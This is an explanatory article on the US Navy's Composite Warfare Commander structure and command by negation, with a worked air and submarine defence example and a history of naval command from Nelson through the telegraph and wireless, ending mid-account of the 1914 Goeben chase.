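# The Composite Warfare Commander, command by negation, and delegation to autonomous systems

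## What are the Composite Warfare Commander and command by negation?

The Composite Warfare Commander (CWC) construct is the US Navy's usual way of dividing command over a group of warships at sea. One senior officer leads the force, and several subordinate officers each run one kind of fight across all its ships, such as defence against aircraft and missiles or the hunt for submarines. The subordinates act, or announce that they are about to, without asking permission, and the senior officer steps in only to forbid or change something. American officers call this command by negation, or "command by veto". The Navy developed the construct during the Cold War for battle against a comparable rival fleet, and a footnote in the U.S. Navy's *NWP 3* (2021), a manual on fleet warfare, adds that its worth in a global fleet war is still untested.

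### The force and the threats to it

The force is most often a carrier strike group, made up of an aircraft carrier, its aircraft and the warships that escort it, with some 7,500 people altogether. No two groups are exactly alike. DVIDS's *Carrier Strike Group 1 welcomes new commander* (2026), a release from the US military's news service, lists the San Diego group's units as the carrier *Carl Vinson*, an air wing, a cruiser, two destroyers of newer types and a squadron of other destroyers. DVIDS's *CSG-2 Hosts Change of Command* (2026) lists Carrier Strike Group 2's as the carrier *Dwight D. Eisenhower*, nine squadrons of aircraft and at least five destroyers. One or two submarines often accompany a group.

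The carrier's 65 to 70 aircraft do most of the attacking, and the escorts carry most of the radars, sonars and missiles that protect the carrier. But escorts also launch cruise missiles at targets ashore, and the carrier's fighters fly defensive patrols.

Aircraft and missiles can attack such a group from the air, warships and armed boats from the surface, and submarines from underwater with torpedoes. Each threat requires its own sensors, weapons and expertise. A submarine hunt can last for days, while a missile attack may be over in a minute or two. These threats can all occur at once, and an admiral who is trying to interpret a sonar contact can't watch the radar at the same time.

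CNA, a research centre that works for the US Navy, noted in 2001 that the CWC concept divided missions by the environment in which they occur and gave warfare commanders authority for both defence and attack. According to CNA, the aim was a command structure that reacts quickly and survives damage. An air defence commander in another ship serves both aims, because that commander does not have to wait for orders from the carrier and can keep fighting if the carrier is hit.

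### Three officers, and the difference between command and control

*Joint Maritime Operations*, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine for naval forces that work with the other services, defines the officer in tactical command (OTC) as the senior officer present who is eligible to take command, or whoever that officer has named to do it. When one group sails alone, its commander is the OTC. When several groups sail together, the OTC is their common superior or someone that superior picks.

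The Composite Warfare Commander directs the defence of the force against all the threats together. The OTC may appoint a separate officer to this post, but in a carrier strike group one rear admiral commonly holds both posts, and is called "the admiral" below.

A warfare commander has authority over one type of warfare across the whole force. The air and missile defence commander, who features in the example below, is traditionally the captain of a cruiser. Other commanders handle surface warfare, submarine warfare and strikes ashore. When the workload is light enough, one officer can handle both surface and submarine warfare as sea combat commander. *Carrier Strike Group 8 Holds Change of Command* (DVIDS, 2026) reports that Rear Admiral Matthew Kawas, who took over the group in July 2026, had earlier led a squadron of five destroyers while serving as sea combat commander for the *Gerald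 R. Ford* carrier strike group. An officer who has worked under a commander's veto may therefore hold that veto in a later tour.

Command and control are distinct, although military writers often pair them. Command is the authority to decide what a force will do and responsibility for the result. Control is the work of directing ships, aircraft and weapons as they carry out that decision. *NDP 6*, an older U.S. Navy doctrine manual, lists five things the two together allow a commander to do: understand the situation, choose a course of action, issue intent and orders, monitor the execution, and evaluate the results. Roughly, choosing the course and issuing the intent belong to command, and monitoring and correcting belong to control.

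An admiral can delegate a great deal of control, and the authority to use it, without giving up responsibility. *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, an article in the *Australian Army Journal*, states that commanders who delegate authority to act always remain accountable. If a subordinate shoots down the wrong aircraft while the admiral says nothing, the admiral still has to answer for it.

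### Four ways to divide one decision

Suppose radar picks up an unidentified aircraft 80 nautical miles from the carrier, flying straight towards it at 480 knots. The aircraft will be overhead in ten minutes and does not answer the radio. It may be an airliner with faulty equipment, or it may be about to attack. The air defence commander thinks any missile must be launched before the aircraft comes within 40 miles, which leaves five minutes to decide.

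The admiral and the air defence commander can divide this decision in four ways, which differ in who must speak before a missile launch and what it means if nobody speaks.

The admiral can keep the whole decision and give a **direct order**. The air defence commander reports what the radar shows, and the ship fires only if the admiral orders it to. Without an order, the ship holds fire, even if the radio has failed. That is safe if the aircraft is an airliner but dangerous if it is attacking.

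Under **command by consent**, the air defence commander judges whether the aircraft is hostile, but needs the admiral's approval to shoot. If the admiral doesn't reply, the commander holds fire. Checking a proposal takes the admiral less effort than working out the answer from the raw picture, but the exchange takes time, and at this speed the aircraft travels four miles during a thirty-second conversation.

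**Command by negation** reverses the default. In the Australian article's terms, the subordinate may assume approval of the stated intent unless the commander countermands or modifies it. The air defence commander announces an intention to engage the aircraft at 40 miles and starts preparing the shot. The admiral can veto the plan or amend it by ordering another radio warning or sending a fighter to take a look. If the admiral says nothing, the air defence commander fires the missile.

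An admiral who stays silent may agree, but may also be busy on another circuit, not have heard, or be undecided. The air defence commander cannot tell which, and the launch goes ahead in every case. Command by negation therefore requires more of the admiral's attention than it may seem to, because the admiral speaks less but has to listen constantly for any intention that needs stopping.

With **full delegation**, the admiral gives the air defence commander the authority to fire as well as to judge the situation. The commander fires when the situation meets the agreed conditions, and reports afterwards. The commander isn't waiting for an answer, so the admiral's silence has no meaning. The admiral can change the rules for the next aircraft but has no part in the decision about the current one.

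The line between negation and full delegation is less clear in doctrine than in principle. The U.S. Navy describes the commander's power as the ability to deny authority to an *intended* action that a subordinate has signalled, which puts the veto before the act. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell the subordinate to take the required action "without delay, always keeping the OTC informed", and a report that arrives as the missile leaves the ship could satisfy that. The admiral could then stop a second missile but not the first. Whether a superior can use the veto depends on the veto window, the time between learning of an intended action and the last moment anyone can stop it. If the air defence commander announces the shot at 70 miles and fires at 40, the admiral has nearly four minutes. If the announcement comes at 41 miles, the admiral has between seven and eight seconds, so in practice the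 decision is fully delegated.

(The sources also disagree, less importantly, about the names. The Joint Chiefs report that allied publications say "veto"; the Australian article has allied publications tending to say "negation". Both treat the terms as equivalent.)

Navies vary which of the four they use according to the action. The Australian article describes commanders who give full autonomy for some actions, partial autonomy for others and attach caveats to the rest. Launching a helicopter, streaming a sonar array behind the ship and sailing near contested waters can each have their own setting. When another warship or an aircraft challenges the ship by radio, a warfare officer (who runs the fight from the operations room) may be free to send an authorised reply without asking, but may have to tell the captain immediately afterwards. The setting can also change with the level of threat,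 the readiness of the weapons, or whether the captain is in the room.

This sliding scale has two exceptions. The first is self-defence, where a delegate may always use force, and is expected to, telling the commander afterwards. If the unidentified aircraft fires on the ship, for example, the delegate is expected to defend it, however the admiral had divided the decision. The second, on the Australian account, is the launch of strike weapons such as Tomahawk cruise missiles, which a ship's captain never delegates to a warfare officer.

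### "Unless otherwise directed"

Command by negation is used mostly for matters that don't involve missiles, and its everyday form is a report marked UNODIR, for "unless otherwise directed". A captain tells the superior what the ship is about to do and then does it. The superior doesn't have to sign anything and replies only to object.

For example, a destroyer captain might write, "UNODIR, leaving station at 1400 to investigate a drifting vessel twelve miles north, returning by 1700." The outcome would probably be the same if the captain instead wrote, "Request permission to leave station at 1400," but the destroyer would then have to stay on station until a superior approved. With the UNODIR report, the captain can leave without a reply, so a superior needs to respond only to object.

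The time in the message sets the deadline for the superior to object. If the captain plans to act at 1400 and sends the report at noon, the superior has two hours to veto the plan. A report sent at 1359 leaves almost no time to do so. A captain can thus use UNODIR to keep a superior honestly informed or to avoid being told no, and the wording of the message may not show which.

A getAbstract summary of a leadership book by Dawson, a former battle group commander, and Taylor Baldwin Kiland describes UNODIR as the principle that gives a commanding officer wide discretion over how to carry out the ship's mission. The admiral delegates to the air defence commander in the same way, but has minutes rather than hours to object.

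### Centralised and decentralised execution

Execution is centralised when the senior officer approves or directs each action as it comes up, as under direct orders and command by consent. It is decentralised when subordinates decide for themselves which actions to take, within limits the senior officer has set, as under command by negation and full delegation.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe naval practice as "centralized guidance, collaborative planning, and decentralized control and execution". In the aircraft example, the admiral and the warfare commanders will have agreed long before the radar contact when to warn an unidentified aircraft by radio, when to send a fighter, and what behaviour makes it hostile. Some of this planning takes the form of pre-planned responses, which are actions the force takes at once when a stated condition occurs. The admiral therefore shapes the outcome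 even without speaking during those five minutes. The Joint Chiefs treat such planning as part of command by negation, because a dispersed force cannot work out its response to each threat from scratch.

The U.S. Navy bases its case for decentralising on an argument from the military historian Martin van Creveld. A commander in war nearly always knows less than the task requires, so the organisation can either process more information or arrange itself to need less. Centralised execution relies on processing more, since the admiral must see what the air defence commander sees before deciding. Under command by negation, the admiral needs only enough information to recognise a mistake. The Navy therefore considers the arrangement a nuanced form of mission command, in which a commander states the purpose and leaves subordinates to choose the means. Schaub (2017), in *Mission Command and the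 United States Navy*, denies that the two are equivalent.

Command by negation still requires communication fast enough for a report to reach the admiral, and a "no" to return, before the missile leaves. If communications were very slow, the admiral could not veto anything in time and would have to delegate fully. If they were instant and the admiral's attention had no limit, asking for consent would have almost no drawback. Command by negation seems to belong somewhere in between, so the first question is whether it arose because the telegraph, wireless and satellites sped up communication.

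The other question is whether command by negation can extend to machines. In one mode, the Aegis combat system aboard Australia's Hobart-class destroyers fires at threats that match pre-programmed settings unless a human intervenes, which is command by negation. In another, a human must act before the missile can leave the ship, which is command by consent. In both modes, the computer takes the place of the air defence commander.

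## How does authority pass through a force organised this way?

The Joint Chiefs of Staff assume that when an admiral assigns a warfare function to a subordinate, the subordinate also receives whatever authority is necessary to command, control and coordinate it. The admiral must therefore specify what the subordinate may not do, because any of that authority the admiral forgets to withhold passes to the subordinate.

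The admiral also decides how much of the organisation to set up. The Joint Chiefs list five warfare commanders, five functional group commanders and eight coordinators, so an OTC who filled every post would supervise eighteen officers. The U.S. Naval War College's *Maritime Staff Reference Guide* (2025) warns that adding subordinate units gives a commander more decisions to make and slows reactions. An admiral can leave posts empty, combine them or depart from the usual pattern, because the U.S. Navy's manual on fleet warfare treats all doctrine as "authoritative but not prescriptive".

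### What each officer may start

When a separate CWC runs the defence, the OTC keeps close control of attacks ashore and of some operations to control the sea. The OTC can veto both the CWC and the warfare commanders. An admiral who holds both posts has to supervise defence loosely and attack closely. This difference in supervision probably reflects urgency as much as importance, since the response to an incoming missile can't wait for an admiral's decision, as a strike on an airfield usually can.

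Below them, the freedom to act varies a good deal from post to post.

| Post | Usual holder in a carrier strike group | What the holder may start without asking | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air and missile defence commander | Captain of the most capable or experienced air defence ship | Moving assigned ships, launching alert fighters, giving fighters their patrol stations | Must obey weapons control measures from the air defence commander for the whole theatre |
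| Antisubmarine warfare commander | Commodore of the destroyer squadron, aboard the flagship | Moving assigned ships and aircraft, hunting and attacking submarines, launching alert aircraft | Can only recommend how to divide the water between friendly submarines and other forces |
| Surface warfare commander | Commodore of the destroyer squadron, usually aboard the carrier | Moving assigned ships, engaging hostile vessels, launching the group's aircraft against them | Must go to the CWC for further air support |
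| Strike warfare commander | Commander of the carrier's air wing, aboard the flagship | Directing assigned strike forces, including attacks on ships far from the group | Usually does not plan or direct Tomahawk missions |
| Information warfare commander | A senior information warfare officer | Working for an information advantage around the group and supporting the other commanders | Recommends targets to higher headquarters |
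| Functional group commander | Depends on the task | Whatever the CWC has authorised for that task | Narrower and often temporary duties |
| Coordinator | Depends on the resource | Nothing | Carries out the tasking of others |

A sea combat commander has the powers of both the antisubmarine and the surface commander.

The air defence commander, who is subject to the admiral's veto, also holds one. The Joint Chiefs give this officer command by negation over every air and missile defence action that other units of the force begin. A destroyer captain who sees a missile coming can therefore fire without waiting for permission, and the air defence commander can tell the destroyer to stop. The admiral can overrule both. In a fast engagement the air defence commander's veto matters more than the admiral's, because the air defence commander is already watching the radar picture and the admiral may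 be looking at something else.

Functional group commanders handle particular jobs that draw on ships from several warfare commanders. One arranges the screen of escorts around the carrier, and another runs the refuelling of ships under way. Others deal with mines, ballistic missiles, or boarding merchant ships to enforce an embargo. The CWC controls these commanders by negation, and once authorised they may start actions themselves. Boardings are controlled more tightly, with the interception commander authorising the boarding and an on-scene commander then deciding whether to go ahead or abort.

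Coordinators manage shared resources such as helicopters, airspace and the common picture of radar tracks. The Joint Chiefs allow them to carry out assigned tasks but not to begin "autonomous actions". Even if a helicopter element coordinator knows that a fuelled, armed helicopter is idle while a submarine closes on the carrier, the coordinator may not send it to attack without an order from a warfare commander.

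The restriction prevents a coordinator from committing a shared resource before the officers responsible for the fight have chosen how to use it. It also means that an admiral's silence affects the two kinds of officer differently. If the antisubmarine commander announces an attack and hears nothing, the attack goes ahead, but a coordinator who does the same still has no authority to carry it out.

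### One ship, several commanders

A modern destroyer carries sonar for finding submarines, missiles for shooting down aircraft, and guns and missiles for fighting ships, so three warfare commanders may want to use it in the same hour. The Joint Chiefs allow them to share it, and one commander can have priority for the ship's sonar while its missiles support another. Functional group commanders may also use a weapon or sensor on a ship that someone else controls.

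A destroyer can listen for a submarine and fire at an aircraft at the same time, but it can't be both north and south of the carrier. Only one commander at a time therefore holds tactical control (TACON), the authority to direct the ship's movements and manoeuvres for a given task. The ship's captain takes orders about where to go from that commander alone, however many others ask to use the ship's equipment.

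Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Maritime Operations* (2025), a commander who wants to move a ship that another officer controls sends the order through that officer. If the two can't agree, the OTC or the CWC decides. The OTC should also state in advance when control of a ship will change hands, so that a destroyer, for example, can pass from the air defence commander to the antisubmarine commander without dispute when there is a submarine contact.

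Aircraft cause similar disputes. The air defence, antisubmarine and surface commanders may each order alert aircraft to launch. The antisubmarine and surface commanders can both want the same helicopter, since it may be able to attack either a submarine or a missile boat. Combining their posts into a single sea combat commander removes this dispute, because one person then weighs both needs. Otherwise the CWC has to set priorities.

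Command by negation can't resolve a conflict between two subordinates who want to use the same ship. If one intends to send a destroyer north and the other intends to send it south, the admiral can't approve both plans by staying silent and has to give a direct order. An admiral who has assigned the ships badly will have to do this more often, probably at the worst time.

### What the admiral and higher commanders settle before the fight

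Most of what a warfare commander is allowed to do is written down before any enemy appears. The commander of all the naval forces in an operation, normally the admiral's superior, issues an operation order, amendments to it, a daily message of intentions, and standing "operational tasking" messages on particular subjects. The Joint Chiefs expect updates every day, and sometimes every hour. The admiral then issues more detailed instructions to the group.

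Higher command issues rules of engagement, which state when and against whom the force may use its weapons. These rules can allow one part of an action and forbid the next. If they forbid attacks on submarines, the antisubmarine commander can still hunt and follow one without asking permission. The Joint Chiefs think this is worth doing because a submarine threatens a much smaller area when its position is known.

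Weapons control status is a simpler setting for air defence. Under "weapons free", a ship may fire at any aircraft its crew has not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at aircraft identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", which navies often call "weapons safe", it may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.

The admiral's staff also draws areas on the chart and links an action to each. The outermost is the surveillance area, which extends as far as the force can keep a systematic watch. The innermost is the vital area around whatever the force must protect. It extends at least to the range from which the enemy is likely to release weapons, since the defenders want to stop an attacker before that point. The classification, identification and engagement area (CIEA) lies between the two and is meant to give a commander room to decide. The force must identify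 and monitor everything it detects there and be able to escort, cover or engage it, but does not have to destroy everything.

The Joint Chiefs relate the size of the CIEA to the speed of the threat, the force's reaction time and the time the warfare commander wants for a decision. They don't give a formula, but the simplest version would be:

depth of area = speed of threat × (time to decide + time to react)

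A commander who wants four minutes to decide and one to react needs 40 miles of room against an aircraft flying at 480 knots, or eight nautical miles a minute. If the aircraft flies twice as fast, the commander needs 80 miles or has only a minute and a half to decide. A force near a coast may lack that room because it has to work inside the enemy's weapons range from the start, so the Joint Chiefs advise planning for contacts that first appear inside the vital area.

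Pre-planned responses are used when there is no time for discussion. A commander might order in advance that any ship able to hit a missile heading for the force should fire at once and report afterwards. The crew then only has to recognise that the situation has arisen.

Together these instructions set the limits within which silence counts as permission. Outside those limits, command by negation reverts to command by consent, and the subordinate must wait for approval. Suppose the status is "weapons tight" and the air defence commander announces an intention to shoot down an unidentified aircraft. The admiral's silence does not change the status to "weapons free". Unless the aircraft attacks, the air defence commander must either identify it or ask for new authority and wait for an answer.

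The admiral may not have the missing authority either. Weapons control measures for air defence can come from a theatre commander ashore, and a naval commander can't set a lower state of readiness for ballistic missile defence than the theatre's air defence commander has ordered. A separate submarine operating authority manages who may be where underwater. Its instructions may let the antisubmarine commander attack at once in one area but require a check for friendly submarines in the next, where the admiral's silence isn't enough to authorise an attack.

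### An attack from the air and from underwater

The attack below is invented, as are its times and distances, but each officer uses only the powers that doctrine provides.

A carrier sails with a cruiser and two destroyers, one to the north and one to the south. The admiral, who is both OTC and CWC, is aboard the carrier with the commodore, who is sea combat commander, and the air wing commander, who handles strikes. The cruiser's captain is the air defence commander and has TACON of the northern destroyer, while the commodore has TACON of the southern one. War has begun, the rules of engagement allow attacks on identified enemies, and the air defence status is "weapons tight". The submarine operating authority has kept friendly submarines away from the carrier. The vital area extends 100 miles, the range of the enemy bombers' missiles.

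**Minute 0.** The northern destroyer's sonar picks up a possible submarine 12 miles from the carrier, and the destroyer reports it to the commodore. Under a pre-planned response the carrier turns away, and the commodore orders the alert helicopter to launch. The helicopter coordinator arranges the launch. The admiral learns of both actions from reports and could cancel either, but has no reason to.

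At **minute 2**, the helicopter takes off. The commodore also wants the northern destroyer to close on the contact, but the air defence commander controls the destroyer's movements, so the request goes to the cruiser.

**At minute 3**, a radar aircraft detects four aircraft 200 miles to the north, heading for the carrier at 480 knots. The air defence commander launches the alert fighters and sends the fighters already on patrol to identify the four aircraft. Because an air attack from the north is likely, the air defence commander also refuses to release the northern destroyer.

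At minute 4, the air defence commander announces that the fighters will shoot at 140 miles if the aircraft prove hostile. The aircraft will reach that range halfway through minute 10, so the admiral has six and a half minutes to veto the plan. Meanwhile, the commodore takes the dispute about the destroyer to the admiral.

At minute 5, the admiral gives a direct order that the northern destroyer stay where it is and that the commodore use the southern one. Neither subordinate could have settled the matter by announcing an intention.

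**At minute 9**, the fighters identify the aircraft as enemy bombers, which meets the "weapons tight" condition for firing. At almost the same moment, the helicopter confirms the submarine with its sonar. The commodore announces a torpedo attack at minute 10.

The admiral now has one minute to veto the torpedo and a minute and a half to veto the fighters' missiles. The admiral has had most of six minutes to think about the bombers but is only now hearing about the torpedo. Vetoing the torpedo would be most useful if the admiral knew something the commodore did not, for instance that an allied submarine had just reported itself off course and might be nearby. If the admiral is still studying the bombers and has not read that message, the torpedo goes into the water anyway.

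At minute 10, the helicopter drops its torpedo. Half a minute later, the fighters fire and bring down two of the four bombers. The helicopter crew reports to the commodore and the fighter crews to the air defence commander, and both commanders inform the admiral.

**At minute 15 and a half**, the surviving bombers reach the edge of the vital area and release four missiles. The missiles fly at ten miles a minute and will need ten minutes to reach the carrier. The air defence commander warns the force. The missiles then descend close to the waves, where the radar aircraft loses them.

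At minute 24, the cruiser, close to the carrier, detects the missiles again at 15 miles, with 90 seconds left. The pre-planned response applies, and ships fire without waiting. The air defence commander can still stop a ship that is shooting at the wrong thing, such as a returning fighter, though perhaps only after its first missile has gone. The admiral has no useful part in these decisions, but had eight and a half minutes between the bombers' launch and this moment to amend the response, perhaps by moving the returning fighters to a safer route. The admiral could therefore change the plan for the shots long after vetoing any one of them had become unrealistic.

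### If the flagship is lost

Suppose the submarine torpedoes the carrier at minute 4, just as the dispute about the destroyer reaches the admiral, and the blast cuts off everyone in the carrier's command spaces.

The air defence commander is in the cruiser and carries on. The intention to engage the bombers at 140 miles still stands, although no one is left to veto it. CNA described this resilience as an aim of the arrangement. But the benefit is uneven. The same hit has removed the OTC, the CWC, the sea combat commander and the strike warfare commander, because American practice usually puts three or four of the most important officers in the same ship.

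The remedy is to name alternates. The Joint Chiefs advise that the alternate antisubmarine commander be another destroyer squadron commodore or, if there isn't one, the captain of an antisubmarine ship who has no other warfare command. Here that would be the captain of the southern destroyer. NATO advises issuing orders in advance that name a standby OTC. If the OTC can't exercise command, the next eligible senior officer present takes over and keeps command unless ordered otherwise.

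That officer could well be the cruiser's captain, who would then hold the veto over their own decisions as air defence commander. This makes the alternate air defence commander important even though the original one is unhurt. Doctrine places the alternate in a second air defence ship, under a captain without another warfare command. Handing over the air battle would let a second officer check air defence decisions again, but it would also mean changing commanders while bombers are approaching, so a sensible captain might wait ten minutes before doing it.

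There is also no one with the authority to settle the dispute over the northern destroyer until someone takes command. The ship stays where it is, because the air defence commander has TACON and hasn't agreed to release it. Losing the admiral therefore does little to stop subordinates acting within their own areas, but they have no way to settle a conflict between those areas.

### If the admiral orders radio silence

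An enemy can find a force by its transmissions, so an admiral may restrict the use of radio, radar and sonar, a practice called emission control. Suppose the group is under complete radio silence when the northern destroyer hears the submarine. The destroyer can listen without giving itself away, but it can't radio a report. Signal lamps are slow and work only between ships in sight of each other.

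When the radios are off, the admiral can veto only commanders aboard the same ship. The commodore is aboard the carrier and can still tell the admiral what is about to happen, and be told no. The air defence commander in the cruiser can't announce an intention or receive a veto, so the delegation becomes complete. Putting warfare commanders in the flagship makes it easier for an enemy to disable the force's leadership in one attack, but it protects the admiral's veto during radio silence.

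During the silence, subordinates then have to rely almost entirely on orders written beforehand. These should specify what each ship does during the silence and which events end it, since hiding serves little purpose once bombers have found the group. NATO tells commanders to assume that an able enemy will disrupt their communications, and wants subordinates to act on their understanding of the commander's intent without relying on constant contact. This is close to normal for submarines, aircraft and minehunters, because their communications are limited and a commander may be unable to send them new instructions for long periods.

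### Command by veto in NATO, and newer American editions

NATO uses nearly the same structure, with the same five principal warfare commanders, and its description of command by veto closely matches the American one. The NATO and American versions differ more in what a subordinate can assume.

Under American doctrine, authority comes with the function by default. NATO grants it more narrowly: the principal warfare commanders collect and pass on information, and have authority to respond to threats "in some situations". An officer moving from an American group to an allied one should check which situations those are. NATO also lets coordinators control specified forces, but the coordinators still follow the policies of the OTC or CWC and respond to the warfare commanders' tasking.

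The Joint Chiefs and NATO differ more sharply on air defence. The Joint Chiefs place all forces fighting aircraft and missiles under the control measures of the theatre's air commanders, whatever their chain of command. NATO largely frees a naval task group from the land-based air defence commander while the group is defending itself. The OTC's own settings would then matter more, and there would be fewer outside limits on what a commander could permit by staying silent.

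A government that lends a ship to NATO may limit its use because of its own rules of engagement, its reading of international law, or a wish to keep its ships together. If a warfare commander announces an attack by a frigate whose government has forbidden it, the frigate still may not fire, even if the OTC doesn't object. An allied OTC has to know these restrictions before assigning ships, or a warfare commander may discover them during the attack.

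NATO doesn't expect any commander to rely on veto alone. Detailed control, with explicit orders from above, suits ships manoeuvring in formation, the management of airspace and operations under restrictive rules of engagement. It works badly when time is short or communications fail. NATO also warns commanders against taking more control after every mistake, and tells subordinates that neither total silence nor repeated requests for approval will build trust. Command by negation is difficult in this respect because a subordinate has to report often enough for the admiral to be able to use the veto, without asking so often that the admiral ends up making the decisions again.

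The Joint Chiefs set out these powers in the 2018 edition of *Joint Maritime Operations* (JP 3-32), amended in September 2021. The U.S. Naval War College's *Joint Maritime Operations Syllabus and Study Guide* for 2026–27 lists newer editions of both JP 3-32, dated 4 December 2023, and NWP 3-56, the Navy's own composite warfare manual, dated January 2024, so some of the detailed powers may have changed. The Navy manual's title changed from *Composite Warfare: Maritime Operations at the Tactical Level of War* to *Maritime Operations at the Tactical Level of Warfare*, but the Navy kept the composite warfare construct. The college still assigns reading on the "Navy CWC Concept" and asks students how it reduces the gaps between one commander's responsibilities and the next.

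## Did the telegraph, wireless and satellites centralise command at sea or spread it?

A common explanation of command by negation is that technology forced admirals to delegate. On this account, an admiral directed the whole fleet in person for some 400 years. Then aircraft, radar and satellites sped up battle and gave the flagship more information than one officer could use, while better radios let subordinates act alone and still keep the admiral informed.

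*Command at Sea* (Palmer, 2007), a history of naval command since the sixteenth century, gives reason to doubt both parts of that story. Palmer finds that communication improved over those centuries, but that other technologies left admirals less time to decide, and that they never had the means or the time to direct subordinates in battle. Most tried anyway, and treated each new way of sending messages as a chance to control more. So the old fleets were less centrally run than the story implies, and better communication tended to centralise authority long before anyone claimed it did the opposite.

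### Flags and Nelson's captains

Flag signals could convey only a limited set of meanings from a code book, and only to ships that could see them. Gun smoke, rain or sails could hide them. *Hardware, Not Humans* (Clarity, 2015), a US Navy aviator's essay on technology and micromanagement, dates British enthusiasm for control by signal to the years after the Seven Years' War (1756–63), when the Admiralty took over the signal books of the defeated French. With a better code, an admiral could hope to direct every ship from his flagship.

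According to Vincent's *Nelson and Mission Command*, Admiral Jervis's attack on a Spanish fleet at Cape St Vincent in 1797 was turning into a slow chase when Horatio Nelson, then one of his subordinates, left the line without orders to head off the leading Spanish ships. No other ship followed for almost twenty minutes, until Jervis signalled the rear division to do much the same. At Copenhagen in 1801, Nelson's superior signalled him to break off the action, but Nelson put his telescope to his blind eye and fought on. Modern command by negation does not allow a subordinate to ignore a veto in this way.

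When Nelson commanded a fleet himself, he delegated most of the decisions. His plan for Trafalgar, reproduced in *Letters and Dispatches of Horatio Nelson*, is dated 9 October 1805, twelve days before the battle. It gave his second in command, Vice-Admiral Collingwood, "the entire direction of his Line" once he knew Nelson's intentions. Collingwood's ships were to attack the rear of the enemy fleet "unless otherwise directed from the Commander-in-Chief", and Nelson added that he scarcely expected to direct otherwise. American captains now shorten almost the same words to UNODIR. As a default for captains who could not see or understand the signals, Nelson wrote that no captain could go far wrong if he laid his ship alongside an enemy.

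Nelson had therefore written down something very close to command by negation when his fastest link was signal flags. His veto was weak, because he went below with a fatal wound less than an hour after his flagship opened fire, and the battle continued for another three hours and twenty minutes. From then on Collingwood and the captains had full delegation, although the memorandum had allowed Nelson to direct them otherwise.

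Nelson may not have prepared his captains as well as legend suggests. His flag captain, Edward Berry, wrote that before the battle of the Nile in 1798 every captain knew the admiral's ideas so thoroughly that signals became almost unnecessary. But Vincent reports that the historian Brian Lavery found Nelson never signalled five of those captains, a third of the total, to come aboard. Vincent replies that Nelson could have met them without leaving a record. That's possible, but Vincent infers it from Nelson's character.

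*War at sea 1914-15* (2015), an article on the Australian defence policy site The Strategist, argues that ships sailing in company usually do best when they obey the admiral, and that Nelson's disobedience at Cape St Vincent was an exception. Nelson's victories show that admirals could delegate before fast communication existed, but they can't show how much delegation contributed, because his fleets also had better gunnery and seamanship than their opponents.

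### The telegraph stopped at the shore

The electric telegraph changed relations between admirals and the capital, but it could not direct ships in battle because its cables ended on land. News of Trafalgar took sixteen days to reach London. Handwritten dispatches remained the quickest way to get word from a ship to the Admiralty until the later nineteenth century, according to Friends of HMS Trincomalee, a society devoted to a preserved frigate. By 1902, cables connected all 24 of Britain's overseas naval bases.

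During the Spanish-American War of 1898, President McKinley's White House followed events by telegraph, telephone and map. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Telegraphy and Cable Cutting* reports that Washington could communicate with American vessels in Haiti in as little as twelve minutes. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, a very short urgent message could cross the world in hours, but a full written report from the Philippines took weeks.

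Commodore George Dewey's attack on Manila shows how the telegraph divided authority. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Battle of Manila Bay*, Washington cabled Dewey in February 1898, two months before the war, to gather his squadron at Hong Kong. On 24 April McKinley approved the attack, and Dewey received an order of about two dozen words. It named the target, required him to capture or destroy the Spanish ships and ended "Use utmost endeavor," but it left the method to him. Although the order also required him to go at once, Dewey waited three days for the American consul from Manila, who was bringing news of the defences.

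Dewey destroyed the Spanish squadron on 1 May and cut the cable from Manila to Hong Kong on 2 May. He had first asked the Spanish governor to let both sides use the cable, and cut it only after the governor refused, so he does not appear to have been trying to free himself from his government. He then kept in touch by sending a ship some 600 nautical miles to Hong Kong, according to War on the Rocks' *Silencing the Enemy*. Washington waited almost a week for his first report, and until then had only an inaccurate Spanish account in which he had suffered serious losses.

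The capital had therefore gained control over whether and when a distant squadron would fight. Officers on remote stations lost real independence, as they had been used to making decisions on their own that had grave diplomatic consequences. But the capital gained almost no control over the fighting itself, and it lost contact with a squadron once the ships left the cable port.

### Wireless and the absent admiral

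The Royal Navy first used wireless aboard its warships in the manoeuvres of 1899, and by 1908 a battlecruiser had transmitted over 1,400 miles. London could now give orders to a ship under way. Admiral John Fisher, who ran the Navy from 1904 to 1910, wanted to do this routinely, using a central room in the Admiralty to direct fast ships towards any threat that appeared. The historian Nicholas Lambert has studied this "War Room" in detail, and *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography* connects his account with Fisher's scheme for defending home waters with flotillas of small craft. Lambert's critics reply that the Navy never relied on such a defence. Still, directing ships from London was becoming a habit, and in 1910 another admiral tried to control a battle squadron from the Admiralty while it was on manoeuvres off Spain.

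Early wireless was slower than this ambition required. The Strategist cites an expert's 1906 estimate that visual signals passed from ship to ship covered no more than about two and a half miles a minute, and says wireless was often little faster once operators had dealt with interference and code. At that rate, a message took forty minutes to travel a hundred miles. Scouts and admirals might also each misjudge their own positions by several miles, so their combined error was often greater than the distance anyone could see. The first British form for reporting an enemy by wireless had no space for the position of either the enemy or the reporting ship.

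According to The Strategist, the worst effect of wireless was on how officers behaved. Victorian naval officers obeyed the admiral in everything when he was in sight, down to when to spread the awnings, but used their initiative when he was not. Wireless made a distant admiral seem present. In the manoeuvres before 1914, officers repeatedly failed to act because they assumed that higher authority knew more, sometimes despite what they could see for themselves.

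In August 1914 the British hunted the German battlecruiser *Goeben* and a smaller companion through the Mediterranean. On 30 July, before Britain entered the war, the Admiralty had telegraphed Admiral Milne, the commander-in-chief there, not to let "a superior force" bring him to action unless the French were fighting alongside. Winston Churchill, the minister responsible for the Navy, drafted the message, according to Miller's *Superior Force*. Milne passed it on to Rear-Admiral Troubridge, who a week later had four cruisers on course to intercept the *Goeben*. She was faster than the cruisers and her guns had a longer range. Troubridge decided that she was a superior force and gave up the chase at about four in the morning on 7 August. The National Archives' *The court martial of Rear-Admiral Troubridge* records that the court accepted his reading of the order and acquitted him. Churchill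 later said he had been thinking of the Austrian fleet when he wrote "a superior force".

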